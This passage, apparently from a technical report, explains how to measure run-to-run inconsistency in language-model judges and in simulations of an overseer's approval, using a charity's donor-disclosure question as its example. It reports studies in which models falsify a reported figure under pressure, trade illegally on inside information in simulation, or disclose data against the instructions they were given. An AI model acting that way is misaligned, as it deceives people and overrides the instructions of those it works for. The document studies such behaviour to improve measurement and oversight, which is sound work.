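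Estimating the approval rate precisely takes many runs when the rate is near one half. With 60 approvals in a hundred runs, the interval would narrow to between 0.50 and 0.69, just enough to conclude that approval is the more common verdict. With 240 approvals in four hundred runs, it would run from 0.55 to 0.65.

Even a unanimous batch leaves the true approval rate uncertain. After twenty approvals out of twenty, the rate could still be as low as 0.84. After three out of three, it could be as low as 0.44, and a fair coin gives three identical results a quarter of the time. Many published studies of consistency use only three runs per question, which is enough to estimate the average disagreement over thousands of questions quite well, but not to identify which questions are unstable.

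### How often judges contradict themselves

Most of the evidence about repeated judgments comes from language models that judge other models' writing. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on the same items, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article. In another, it compared two chatbots' conversations with a user and picked the better one or declared a tie.

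| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chatbots | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Accuracy is agreement with human labels, balanced so that guessing would score 50%. No judge reached an alpha of 0.8 on either task. If the two labels for summaries were equally common, the alphas would mean that two runs of Llama disagreed on about a third of the summaries and two runs of Qwen on about a tenth. On the chatbot task, Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

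In a third task, the models rated four qualities of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek and Qwen were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistent on fluency, the only quality on which Llama was the most consistent of the three. A judge's reliability on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another.

Most of this variation did not show up in the judges' overall accuracy, because individual flips largely cancelled out over more than five thousand summaries. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was about two percentage points for Llama and half a point or less for the others. An approval-directed agent acts on single verdicts, so its errors don't cancel out in this way. Wrongly keeping quiet with one donor does not undo telling another by mistake.

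Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy for every judge, by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a typical single run. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the majority beat even the best of the three runs. Switching sampling off lowered performance by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs, so the evidence is weak for Haldar and Hockenmaier's further conclusion that switching it off is harmful. A majority vote over three sampled runs did beat a single deterministic answer, by 1.4 to 3 points.

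Changing the prompt didn't help much. Adding ten worked examples, asking the model to think step by step, or doing both moved alpha by less than 0.02. Additional runs, up to ten in early trials, made no significant difference either. This is expected because more runs give a more precise measure of a judge's inconsistency but don't reduce it.

The chatbot task also shows why the correction for chance matters. Human raters matched the majority human vote 82.7% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.48.

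### Fifty runs per question

Three runs are too few to show how instability is spread across questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) covers 29 questions in ten categories, from coding to ethics, each with two good answers chosen to be close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair fifty times at temperature 1 and could declare a tie. They also scored each answer fifty times on a scale from 1 to 10.

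The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were near that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini never flipped on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never flipped on 10. Each judge also had 8 questions with flip rates above 20%, with maximums of 46% and 56%. Coding, writing and reasoning questions tended to be the least stable, but with only two to four questions per category, the differences were not statistically significant. The charity's 40% would be close to the highest rates measured here.

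With two verdicts, the flip rate can't exceed 50%, because one verdict always gets at least half of the runs. Allowing ties adds a third outcome and raises the maximum to two thirds. On the worst question, the most common outcome had only 22 of the 50 runs, for a flip rate of 56%. If the charity adds "she would accept either" to its list of verdicts, its flip rate can also pass 50%, and comparing it with a two-verdict flip rate would make no sense.

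A more serious complication is that Yagubyan randomized the order of the two answers between runs. This is good practice for finding the better answer, but it means that both sampling and answer order can cause flips. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has no sampling variance, but with random ordering its flip rate would be close to 50%. GPT-4o-mini appeared to favor the first answer, which won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan notes that this could partly be a preference for its own writing, since GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in each pair. The 13.6% is therefore not a clean measure of sampling variance. To get one, the charity should keep "approve" and "reject" in the same order for a whole batch, then run a separate batch with the order reversed.

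The mean flip rate of 13.6% measures how often a run differs from the majority. Yagubyan describes it as about one evaluation in seven changing on a re-run, but the chance that two runs differ from each other is usually higher. Leaving ties aside, this rate implies that two runs disagree 14% to 24% of the time on average, depending on how the flips are spread across questions.

Yagubyan then drew smaller random samples from the fifty runs and checked how often each sample's majority matched the majority of all fifty. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. These figures are averages over easy and hard questions. On the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

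Eleven votes would therefore be too few for the charity. If the true approval rate is 60%, the majority of eleven runs will be "approve" only about 75% of the time. A sensible approach is to run every question five or ten times, then run the close ones many more times. Yagubyan recommends a similar approach, with 20 to 50 runs for ambiguous cases.

The scores were noisy as well. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 45% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs on the same question. This is partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores around 9.3 or 9.4, so there was little real variation in quality to measure. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gap between the two competing answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36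 for the other, so both judges were often choosing a winner between answers that could not be distinguished by their scores. This is a reason for the charity to collect a score as well as a verdict. A 12–8 split with scores clustered around the midpoint would suggest that the forced choice is exaggerating a small difference.

Both of Yagubyan's judges are small, older models from one company, and the pairs of answers were deliberately close as a stress test, so 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for current models or easier questions. Judgments will probably still change more often on some questions than on others, because sampling rarely changes the judgment when one answer is clearly better.

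### Repeated moral verdicts

Whether to tell the donor is a moral question, and several studies have asked models such questions repeatedly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Each model ran at a temperature of 0.4 and had to say whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that it was impossible to tell.

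On a random 200 of the dilemmas they sampled 15 verdicts per model and computed the entropy, divided by its maximum for five verdicts so that it runs from 0 to 1. They also ran all the dilemmas three times:

| Model | Mean normalized entropy, 15 runs | Dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 9.8% |
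| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 13.4% |

One dissenting verdict in fifteen gives a normalized entropy of 0.15. DeepSeek's average could result from about one dissenter in every dilemma, or from none in most dilemmas and a bad split in a minority. The charity's 60–40 split would score 0.42, far above any of these averages. The models would probably have varied more at a temperature of 1.

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva altered a dilemma's text, for instance by retelling the story in the third person, a model's verdict was more likely to change if its identical runs on the original had shown high entropy. To avoid counting the same noise twice, they computed entropy from 14 of the runs and measured changes against the remaining one. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. A few repeats of one prompt can therefore show which questions are worth a larger test with several prompts.

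Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, report a noise floor for the rate of a behavior over many runs. They placed seven models in a simulated company where each could trade illegally on inside information. The rate of illegal trading varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between six batches of 300 runs with identical settings, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation.

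Much of that floor may be chance variation from sampling a limited number of runs. If a model trades illegally half the time, the rate in a batch of 300 has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the highest and lowest of six batches will typically be about 7 points apart. This part of the floor shrinks as batches get larger. With only twenty runs per batch, six batches at the charity's 60% would typically span 28 points. Two colleagues who each ran the simulation twenty times could easily report 50% and 70% and look for a cause when the difference was due to chance.

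Several of the models in that test were older than the nine in the main study, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One scenario in the main study is close to the charity's. An assistant at a financial company is told to send customers a link to the privacy policy, and a customer plainly wants a direct answer about what data the company holds. Libert and colleagues score decisiveness as $1 - 4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that disclose, and average the score over five levels of data sensitivity. This score equals one minus twice the pairwise disagreement, so the charity's split would score 0.04. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20, which corresponds to disclosing in roughly 28% to 72% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction in 85% to 90% of runs.

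Libert and colleagues conclude that those six models give opposite verdicts on the same prompt about half the time. The score doesn't fully support this conclusion, because $p$ is averaged over five paraphrases of the scenario. A model that always disclosed under some paraphrases and never under others could score just as low without ever changing its verdict on the same prompt. The charity can avoid this ambiguity by reporting a separate flip rate for each prompt.

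Huang's panel has the newest models of these three studies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, all at temperature 1. In one part of the study, Huang asked the models to rate how acceptable an action was, on scales such as 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and repeated each wording several times. In 40% of cases the model gave the same number every time, with a range of 9.5% to 78.5% across the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Requiring an identical number is much stricter than requiring an identical verdict, since a change from 70 to 72 counts as a failure. The changes were generally small. Across different wordings of one dilemma, noise between repeats accounted for a median of 9.8% of the variance in a model's ratings, and 27.9% at most. The rest came from the wording, which repeating a single prompt can't reveal.

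These studies suggest that recent models give the same answer each time to most moral questions and vary on a minority. Models differ too much for the charity to rely on a figure measured on another model, particularly if it uses something newer, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. It would learn more from twenty calls to its own model.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose the donor question has a correct verdict and the simulator has a flip rate of $f$. With two possible verdicts, a single run is right with probability $1-f$ if the majority is right, and with probability $f$ if the majority is wrong. A high flip rate therefore limits the simulator's accuracy. At 0.40, for example, at most 60% of its runs can be correct. But a low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, since even at zero the runs could all be wrong.

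*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) shows how much consistency and correctness can differ. Nine people and two small language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so their scores gave a clear standard for judging the models' scores.

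| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human scores | Average error (points) | Average overrating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

The more consistent judge was the less accurate one. LLaMA's repeated scores differed by only a fraction of a point, but it overrated the answers by 23 points on average. That overrating is the systematic error $b$ in the formula for squared error. The sampling variance $\sigma^2$ was close to zero, so averaging the three scores removed almost none of the error. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either judge's did with people's scores. Models can share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is also weak evidence of accuracy.

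Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a low setting might explain some of the repetition. The judges were also small and scored answers from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the gap may well be narrower for stronger models. In contrast, the most consistent of Haldar and Hockenmaier's three larger judges was also the most accurate. Consistency and accuracy often improve together as models get better, but an operator who sees only the repeated verdicts can't tell whether that has happened.

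Moral verdicts can go wrong in the same way. Libert and colleagues included versions of their scenarios in which one option was clearly right because everyone involved wanted the same thing and had permission for it. In the financial company scenario, the legal team warned the assistant that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer preferred to read the policy online. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been perfectly decisive in the ambiguous version, often chose to disclose the details anyway. Its score implies that it chose the right option in about 72% of these clear cases. GPT-5.4 wavered in the ambiguous version but got every clear case right.

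Simulated people can also give consistent answers that differ from those of real people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to answer as participants in a study about scarce medical treatment, with ten separate sessions per condition. Individual models often gave the same answer in most of their sessions. The models' average rating of patients' responsibility for harmful habits such as heavy drinking was 4.43 out of 5, and the human average was 4.42. But when asked who should get a kidney, most people chose the patient without the harmful habit, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. A simulation of the charity's director could likewise, in every run, agree with her about what the donor is owed but disagree about what to do.

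## Measuring variation in longer reflection: chains of thought and debates

The director would think for three hours before deciding about the donor, so a simulation that writes out her reasoning or stages a debate is closer to what the assistant is meant to follow than a one-word answer is. The flip rate and the other measures of disagreement still work if each complete chain of thought or debate counts as one run. But a longer run gives small differences more time to affect the answer, and it can end in a confident answer that the next run contradicts.

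### How an early difference carries forward

Because a model computes each token from the text so far, an early difference can affect the rest of a chain. In the earlier example, 30% of the chains that opened by discussing authority ended in approval, compared with 90% of those that opened by discussing what the donor is owed.

Let $q_t$ be the probability that a run will end in approval, given its text up to step $t$. Before the first word, $q_t$ is 0.594, the overall approval rate. After the opening it is either 0.30 or 0.90, and once the model has written its verdict it is 1 or 0. At every step, the average of the next value over all the ways the text could continue equals the present value:

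$$\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1} \mid \text{text so far}] = q_t.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises and falls but on average stays the same.

As the chain gets longer, the uncertainty moves. Part of it lies inside each run, because the text so far doesn't yet settle the verdict, and part lies in the differences between runs. The two parts always add up to the same total:

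$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[q_t(1-q_t)] + \operatorname{Var}(q_t), \qquad p = 0.594.$$

| Point in the chain | Uncertainty left inside a run | Variance between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | 0.241 | 0 | 0.241 |
| After the opening | 0.151 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| After the verdict | 0 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

Each run may be close to certain by the time the model reaches its verdict, even though the runs disagree with one another. The charity would not be able to detect this disagreement from the probability of the verdict token in one chain, only by running the model again from the beginning.

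An early difference between chains doesn't have to grow. If the chains that open with authority usually turned to the donor's interests by the third paragraph, both openings might lead to approval 60% of the time. The charity can check by saving the first paragraph of ten chains and generating twenty continuations from each. If the opening made no difference, the highest and lowest of the ten approval rates would typically differ by about 34 percentage points. Rates that cluster around 30% and 90% would show that the opening matters.

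Verdicts reached through a chain of thought may vary more or less than single judgments, because asking for reasoning starts a different process with its own approval rate. If the model approves in 60% of runs when it judges directly and in 95% when it reasons first, reasoning has made the runs agree more.

### What thinking mode changes

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered every scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode, with the same weights in both. Madur took the majority verdict in each mode.

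Most of the results concern agreement between models, not between runs of one model. With the five models as raters, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. In instant mode, the models were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios. The other 21 included familiar controversies such as torturing a suspect to find a bomb. On those 21 scenarios, alpha rose from 0.08 in instant mode to 0.23 in thinking mode, and the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10.

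That rise is weak evidence that thinking brings models together. The 95% interval for the change in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36. A test on the agreeing pairs gave a p-value of 0.026, but Madur notes that this would not be significant after correcting for the roughly twenty comparisons in the analysis. The choice of scenarios also favors a rise, because Madur picked the 21 on which the models disagreed in instant mode. Verdicts that changed for any reason would tend to bring the models closer on those. The models were unanimous on the other 79 in instant mode, so agreement there could only fall, and it did in four. Over all the scenarios, pairs of models agreed about 90% of the time in instant mode and 91% in thinking mode.

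The models also agreed more than one might expect from an alpha of 0.08. An average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that one model disagreed with the other four in about 15 of the 21 scenarios.

In thinking mode, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen used 2,639. Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each answer, and that label changed more often, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. The charity should therefore keep the reasons as well as the verdicts, since two runs may both approve telling the donor, but for reasons that the director would treat very differently.

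On repeated runs, Madur reports only that the three samples disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Three of the models ran at temperature zero, which would have kept this number low. Some of the changes between modes, particularly the 1% figures, may therefore be noise, and the experiment doesn't show whether thinking makes a model's answers more consistent across runs. For the donor question, the charity would have to compare a large batch of chains with a large batch of single judgments. The continuation test needs a model whose full reasoning is visible. In this experiment, DeepSeek and Qwen returned their reasoning in full, while Anthropic and OpenAI returned summaries.

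### Less variation without more accuracy

Reasoning can also reduce variation by moving most runs toward the same answer. In *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), small open models faced 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral norm brought some advantage. In one set of calls, the model reasoned about which option was right for the person in the story. In another, it played that person and replied with a single letter, 32 times per scenario.

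In one scenario, a hospital administrator has to report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that she should report the true figure, but when it played her, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, this model usually took an action it had judged wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap between judgment and action, while the tests detected no gap in three other models. Part of the gap may come from the format, because the models reasoned before judging but not before acting. But removing the pressure from the scenarios made the gap smaller, so the format can't explain all of it.

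Both models with a gap broke the norm less often when they reasoned about the stakes before acting. Reblitz-Richardson compared this reasoning with a non-moral task of the same length, so the effect came from what the models reasoned about and not just from the extra text.

A shift like this also changes the spread. With 20 violations in 32 runs, two random runs disagree about 47% of the time. If reasoning reduced that to 4 in 32, they would disagree about 22% of the time. The runs would look more reliable, but they would be more accurate only if they had moved in the right direction. In further scenarios, obeying a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and another model, GPT-OSS-20B, towards the rule, but its effect on Llama-3.1 was about a seventh as large as in the main scenarios.

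The charity's prompt might well include a written policy requiring the board to approve all letters to donors. Longer reasoning could then turn a 12–8 split into 19 rejections out of 20, even if the director would make an exception for an accounting error.

### The order in which considerations arrive

An overseer who reflects for three hours also reads things in some order. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice about a moral dilemma. They used 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. They varied the order of the reasons, whether both came in one message or in two, which answer the user said they favored, and what other information the user added. Four models gave advice, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and a language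 model scored each final recommendation from −1 (don't do it) to 1 (do it).

Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons between two messages reversed it in 10% to 24%. Irrelevant remarks about the weather made no difference. When users said what they thought they should do, the two Gemini models and GPT shifted towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, while Claude did not shift significantly.

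On average, the order of the reasons had a significant effect only when they came in separate messages, and then the later reason counted for more. New material often outweighed what the model had already written. This would be surprising if the model simply carried its initial view forward, since it answers the first reason before it sees the second and its answer stays in the text.

These reversals show sensitivity to presentation, not sampling variance, because Tennant and colleagues used a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. But they ran each conversation only once, so it is hard to say how many reversals came from numerical noise on the servers or from the scoring model, which gave exactly the same score as human raters 86% of the time.

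The charity can avoid much of the problem by putting the accounts, the grant agreement and the board minutes in one opening message. A second batch with those documents in reverse order would show whether their order still affects the approval rate.

### Why debate can leave the average unchanged

The charity's debate has two speakers on opposite sides and a judge. Researchers more often study a cooperative format in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, the copies vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyzes this format mathematically.

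Suppose five copies simulate the director. Each copy gives a weight $\alpha$ to approving and a weight $\beta$ to rejecting, and it answers "approve" with probability $p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each round, every copy adds one to the weight of a verdict for each copy that gave it, including itself. If $c$ of the $n$ answers were approvals, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha + c}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

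All the copies start with the same weights and see the same answers, so they always share the same $p$, and the expected number of approvals is $np$. Since $\alpha = p(\alpha+\beta)$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{p(\alpha+\beta) + np}{\alpha+\beta+n} = p.$$

The probability of approval is again a martingale, so its average over many debates stays at its starting value however many rounds there are. Choi and colleagues state this result for the correct answer to a question, and conclude that this kind of debate doesn't raise expected accuracy. The algebra is the same for any answer, so the result also applies to the charity example, which has no verified answer.

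For a chain of thought, the martingale property follows from the definition of $q_t$, so it holds whatever the model writes. For a debate, it depends on the assumption, which might be false, that the copies count one another's answers and ignore how good the arguments are.

Choi and colleagues prove that debate produces no average gain for identical copies of a model that all see every answer, and for copies that see only their own earlier answers. A single model that keeps rereading and revising its own verdict fits the second case, so in their theoretical model it gains nothing on average either. The proof can fail when the copies are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbors' answers.

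An urn shows what happens to individual debates. It is an illustration and not the exact model that Choi and colleagues use, because it adds one answer at a time. Put 6 balls marked "approve" and 4 marked "reject" in the urn. Draw one at random, put it back with another of the same kind, and repeat. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. After one draw, the share of approve balls is either 7/11 or 6/11, and its average is

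$$0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{11} = 0.6.$$

The average share across urns stays at 0.6, but in the long run each urn's share settles near its own fixed value. These values have a standard deviation of about 0.15. In about a quarter of the urns the value is below one half, so those urns settle on reject. Adding five answers at a time, as in a debate between five copies, gives a standard deviation of about 0.14.

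The early draws cause most of the drift. The first ball moves the share by several percentage points, and the thousandth by less than a tenth of a point. Each debate therefore eventually looks settled, but largely because of who happened to say what in the opening rounds.

How far the runs drift depends on how many balls the urn starts with:

| Starting balls (approve, reject) | Chance that the first draw is "approve" | Standard deviation of the long-run share | Urns that settle on reject |
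|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 60% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.15 | 25% |
| 60, 40 | 60% | 0.05 | 2% |

The starting number represents how firmly the copies hold their initial views. It has no effect on the first draw, so it can't be estimated from single judgments. A charity that knew only that 60% of single judgments were approvals would have to run whole debates to find out whether one in three or one in fifty ends in rejection.

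Even an endless debate starting from the 6–4 urn is only about as reliable as a vote among eleven independent runs, since both end in "reject" about a quarter of the time. Adding independent runs would make the vote more reliable, but further rounds of debate mostly repeat earlier ones.

*Debate or Vote* reports experiments that fit the theory fairly well. When five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, debated for five rounds on a sentence-completion benchmark, their average individual accuracy barely changed, from 79.0% to 78.7%. On formal logic, however, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which fits less well. In a more direct test, Choi and colleagues paused formal-logic debates after a round and ran the next round five times. The average accuracy of those repeats always stayed within 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy before the round.

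Across seven benchmarks, a simple vote on the initial answers was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. These are small, older models, but a shorter test with GPT-4 on four benchmarks also found little difference between voting and debate.

### Conditions under which debate helps

Debate can improve on its starting point only if something in it favors the right answer, and confidence could do this. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, and trained the models to state it accurately and to take account of the confidence others stated. If confident answers are more often right, and the copies weight answers by confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round.

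The urn shows why. Suppose that drawing "approve" adds four new balls and drawing "reject" adds three. The expected share of approve balls after one draw is then 0.613 instead of 0.6, and in the long run nearly all the balls will be approve balls.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the opening answers more varied by drawing ten and starting the debate from the most varied five. The chance that at least one of the five was correct rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. With both changes, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for voting, and Llama's was 35.2%, compared with 29.0%. On MMLU, a much broader and easier set, the gains over voting were half a percentage point or less.

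Neither method is easy to apply to the charity. Training a model to state accurate confidence requires questions with known answers, and the charity has none about what the director would conclude. Without that training, a model might be more confident when it argues for disclosure. Nearly every debate would then end in approval, replacing almost all of the sampling variance with a systematic error.

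Choosing varied openings also distorts the proportions that the simulation is meant to estimate. If 5% of answers are rejections, five random openings include at least one rejection 23% of the time. Picking the most varied five out of ten raises that to 40%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate what the agents propose at the start from what the debate does with it. A vote leaves room for improvement when at least one agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong, and they call the share of such questions recoverable headroom, $H$. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which the initial vote is right, and $M$ the share on which no agent starts with the right answer. The gain from debate over that vote is

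$$\text{gain} = H R + M I - V L,$$

where $R$ is the share of the headroom that debate recovers, $I$ is how often it finds an answer that nobody proposed, and $L$ is how often it spoils a correct vote. Debate therefore has to rescue more correct minorities, or find more new answers, than it loses correct majorities.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues used four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, chosen for their different strengths. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of questions and at least one copy was right on 84.0%, so the headroom was 11.7 percentage points. After five rounds of debate and a final judging step, accuracy rose 4 points to 76.3%. The share of questions on which any copy still had the right answer also fell to 76.3%. The debate recovered some correct answers held by a minority of copies but lost the rest because the copies converged. On a set of mathematics problems, four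 groups of copies of another model, OLMo-3-7B, had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom but did worse after debating.

A further experiment tested whether agents respond to the content of an argument as well as to the number of agents who support it. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect explanations, removed every mention of the answer, and matched them for length. The correct explanations moved the models further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark. This is direct evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers, at least for questions where good reasoning is recognizable. It is much less certain that a model can recognize an argument this director would accept, since a persuasive argument for disclosure may not persuade her.

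Debating only the hard questions may also help. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) let one lead model answer alone and brought in others only when the probabilities of its answer tokens suggested doubt. On the hardest part of GPQA, this method answered 65.2% of questions correctly, compared with 62.7% for voting and 62.1% for ordinary debate. That part has only 198 questions, so the lead over voting is five questions. The saving in tokens was much clearer, since the method used less than a tenth as many as ordinary debate.

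Their trigger would probably miss the donor question, because after a chain of thought the verdict token can have a probability close to 1 in every run even though the runs split 12–8. For the charity, disagreement between a few complete runs would be a better sign that a question needs more work.

### When discussion moves the average

Discussion can shift the average answer to moral questions even when the setup isn't designed to shift it. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model rated the dilemmas alone, then in groups of two or three copies of itself that discussed them for six rounds and tried to agree.

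In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups were more accepting of the harm than single models, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. All six models showed this shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. When the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that leads to a death, groups and single models did not differ significantly.

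If the copies had only counted one another's answers, we would expect no shift, because they were identical and all took part in the same discussion. Something in the arguments must have moved them all in the same direction. Human groups make a similar shift, apparently because discussion makes people pay more attention to consequences. In the language models, Keshmirian and colleagues found that the shift came from weaker attention to moral norms or greater impartiality between people, depending on the model. The similarity to human groups is therefore not a good reason to trust that a simulated discussion will change its verdict for the reasons that would change the director's mind.

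This shift is systematic rather than sampling variance, so averaging more discussions would not remove it. Suppose 60% of the charity's single judgments are approvals, but 75% of its debates end in approval. Twenty runs of each would not reliably show the difference. The charity would need about 150 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even then, the comparison wouldn't show which figure was right, because that depends on whether the charity's written conditions of reflection have the director thinking alone or consulting other people.

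### Rerunning whole debates

As with repeated single judgments, stable average accuracy can hide changes in individual outcomes. Yoa and colleagues ran their method three times on 500 mathematics problems, shuffling the order of the supporting agents, and got 86.6%, 86.8% and 87.2%. The highest and lowest scores differ by only three problems, but many more answers may have changed between runs. Zhao and colleagues reran their debates with five different seeds and found that selecting copies with different strengths raised average accuracy by about 1 to 2 points over ordinary debate. That average is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how likely a second debate on the same question is to reverse the first.

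To measure that for the donor question, the charity has to restart the debate each time, with new opening arguments, and count the final verdicts. Each debate counts as one observation because its participants have read one another's answers. If 20 debates between five copies end in 12 unanimous approvals and 8 unanimous rejections, the charity has 20 observations. Treating the 100 individual verdicts as separate observations would narrow the 95% interval for the approval rate from 0.39–0.78 to 0.50–0.69, and would wrongly suggest that approval was clearly the more common verdict.

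In debates with two speakers and a judge, the charity can also find out whether the disagreement comes from the speeches or the judge. It saves the transcript of each debate and has the judge rule on it five times. If the judge rules the same way every time on each transcript but the debates still split 12–8, the variation comes from the speeches, and only new debates will measure it. If the rulings on a single transcript split 3–2, much of the variation comes from the judge, and the charity can study it with extra calls to the judge, which cost far less than new debates. The side that speaks last may have an advantage, so the charity should also run a batch with the speaking order reversed.

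## Splitting the spread into model, prompt and run

Every measurement so far has used repeated runs of one model with one prompt. The charity could have chosen another model or worded the prompt differently, and an operator at another charity probably would have. If switching models would move the average score by ten points, a hundred runs of the first model won't reveal it.

### The crossed design

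In a crossed design, several models each answer the same question under the same set of equivalent prompts. Each combination of model and prompt, called a cell, is run several times. With 4 models, 5 prompts and 5 runs per cell, the charity makes 100 calls.

Every model has to answer every prompt. If one model saw only the first two prompts and another saw only the last three, a difference between their averages could come from the models or from the wording. This method of splitting the spread comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 to measure how much a test result depends on things like the examiner and the choice of questions.

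The arithmetic rests on the law of total variance. For a score $S$ and any way of grouping the calls, $G$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid G)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid G]).$$

The first term is the average variance inside the groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' averages. The earlier table of uncertainty along a chain of thought used the same law, with the text so far as the group. Grouping the calls by model and then by prompt splits the variance of one score into three parts:

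$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{run}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{run}}$ is the sampling variance from the previous sections, averaged over the cells. The other two parts would remain no matter how many times the charity ran each cell.

### The variance of an average

Suppose that each score is a general average plus one amount for the model, one for the prompt and one for the run. The average over $M$ models, $P$ prompts and $R$ runs per cell then has variance

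$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar S) = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{MPR}.$$

A model's tendency to score high affects every call to that model, so only adding models reduces its effect. But run noise varies from call to call, so any extra call reduces it, even one to the same model.

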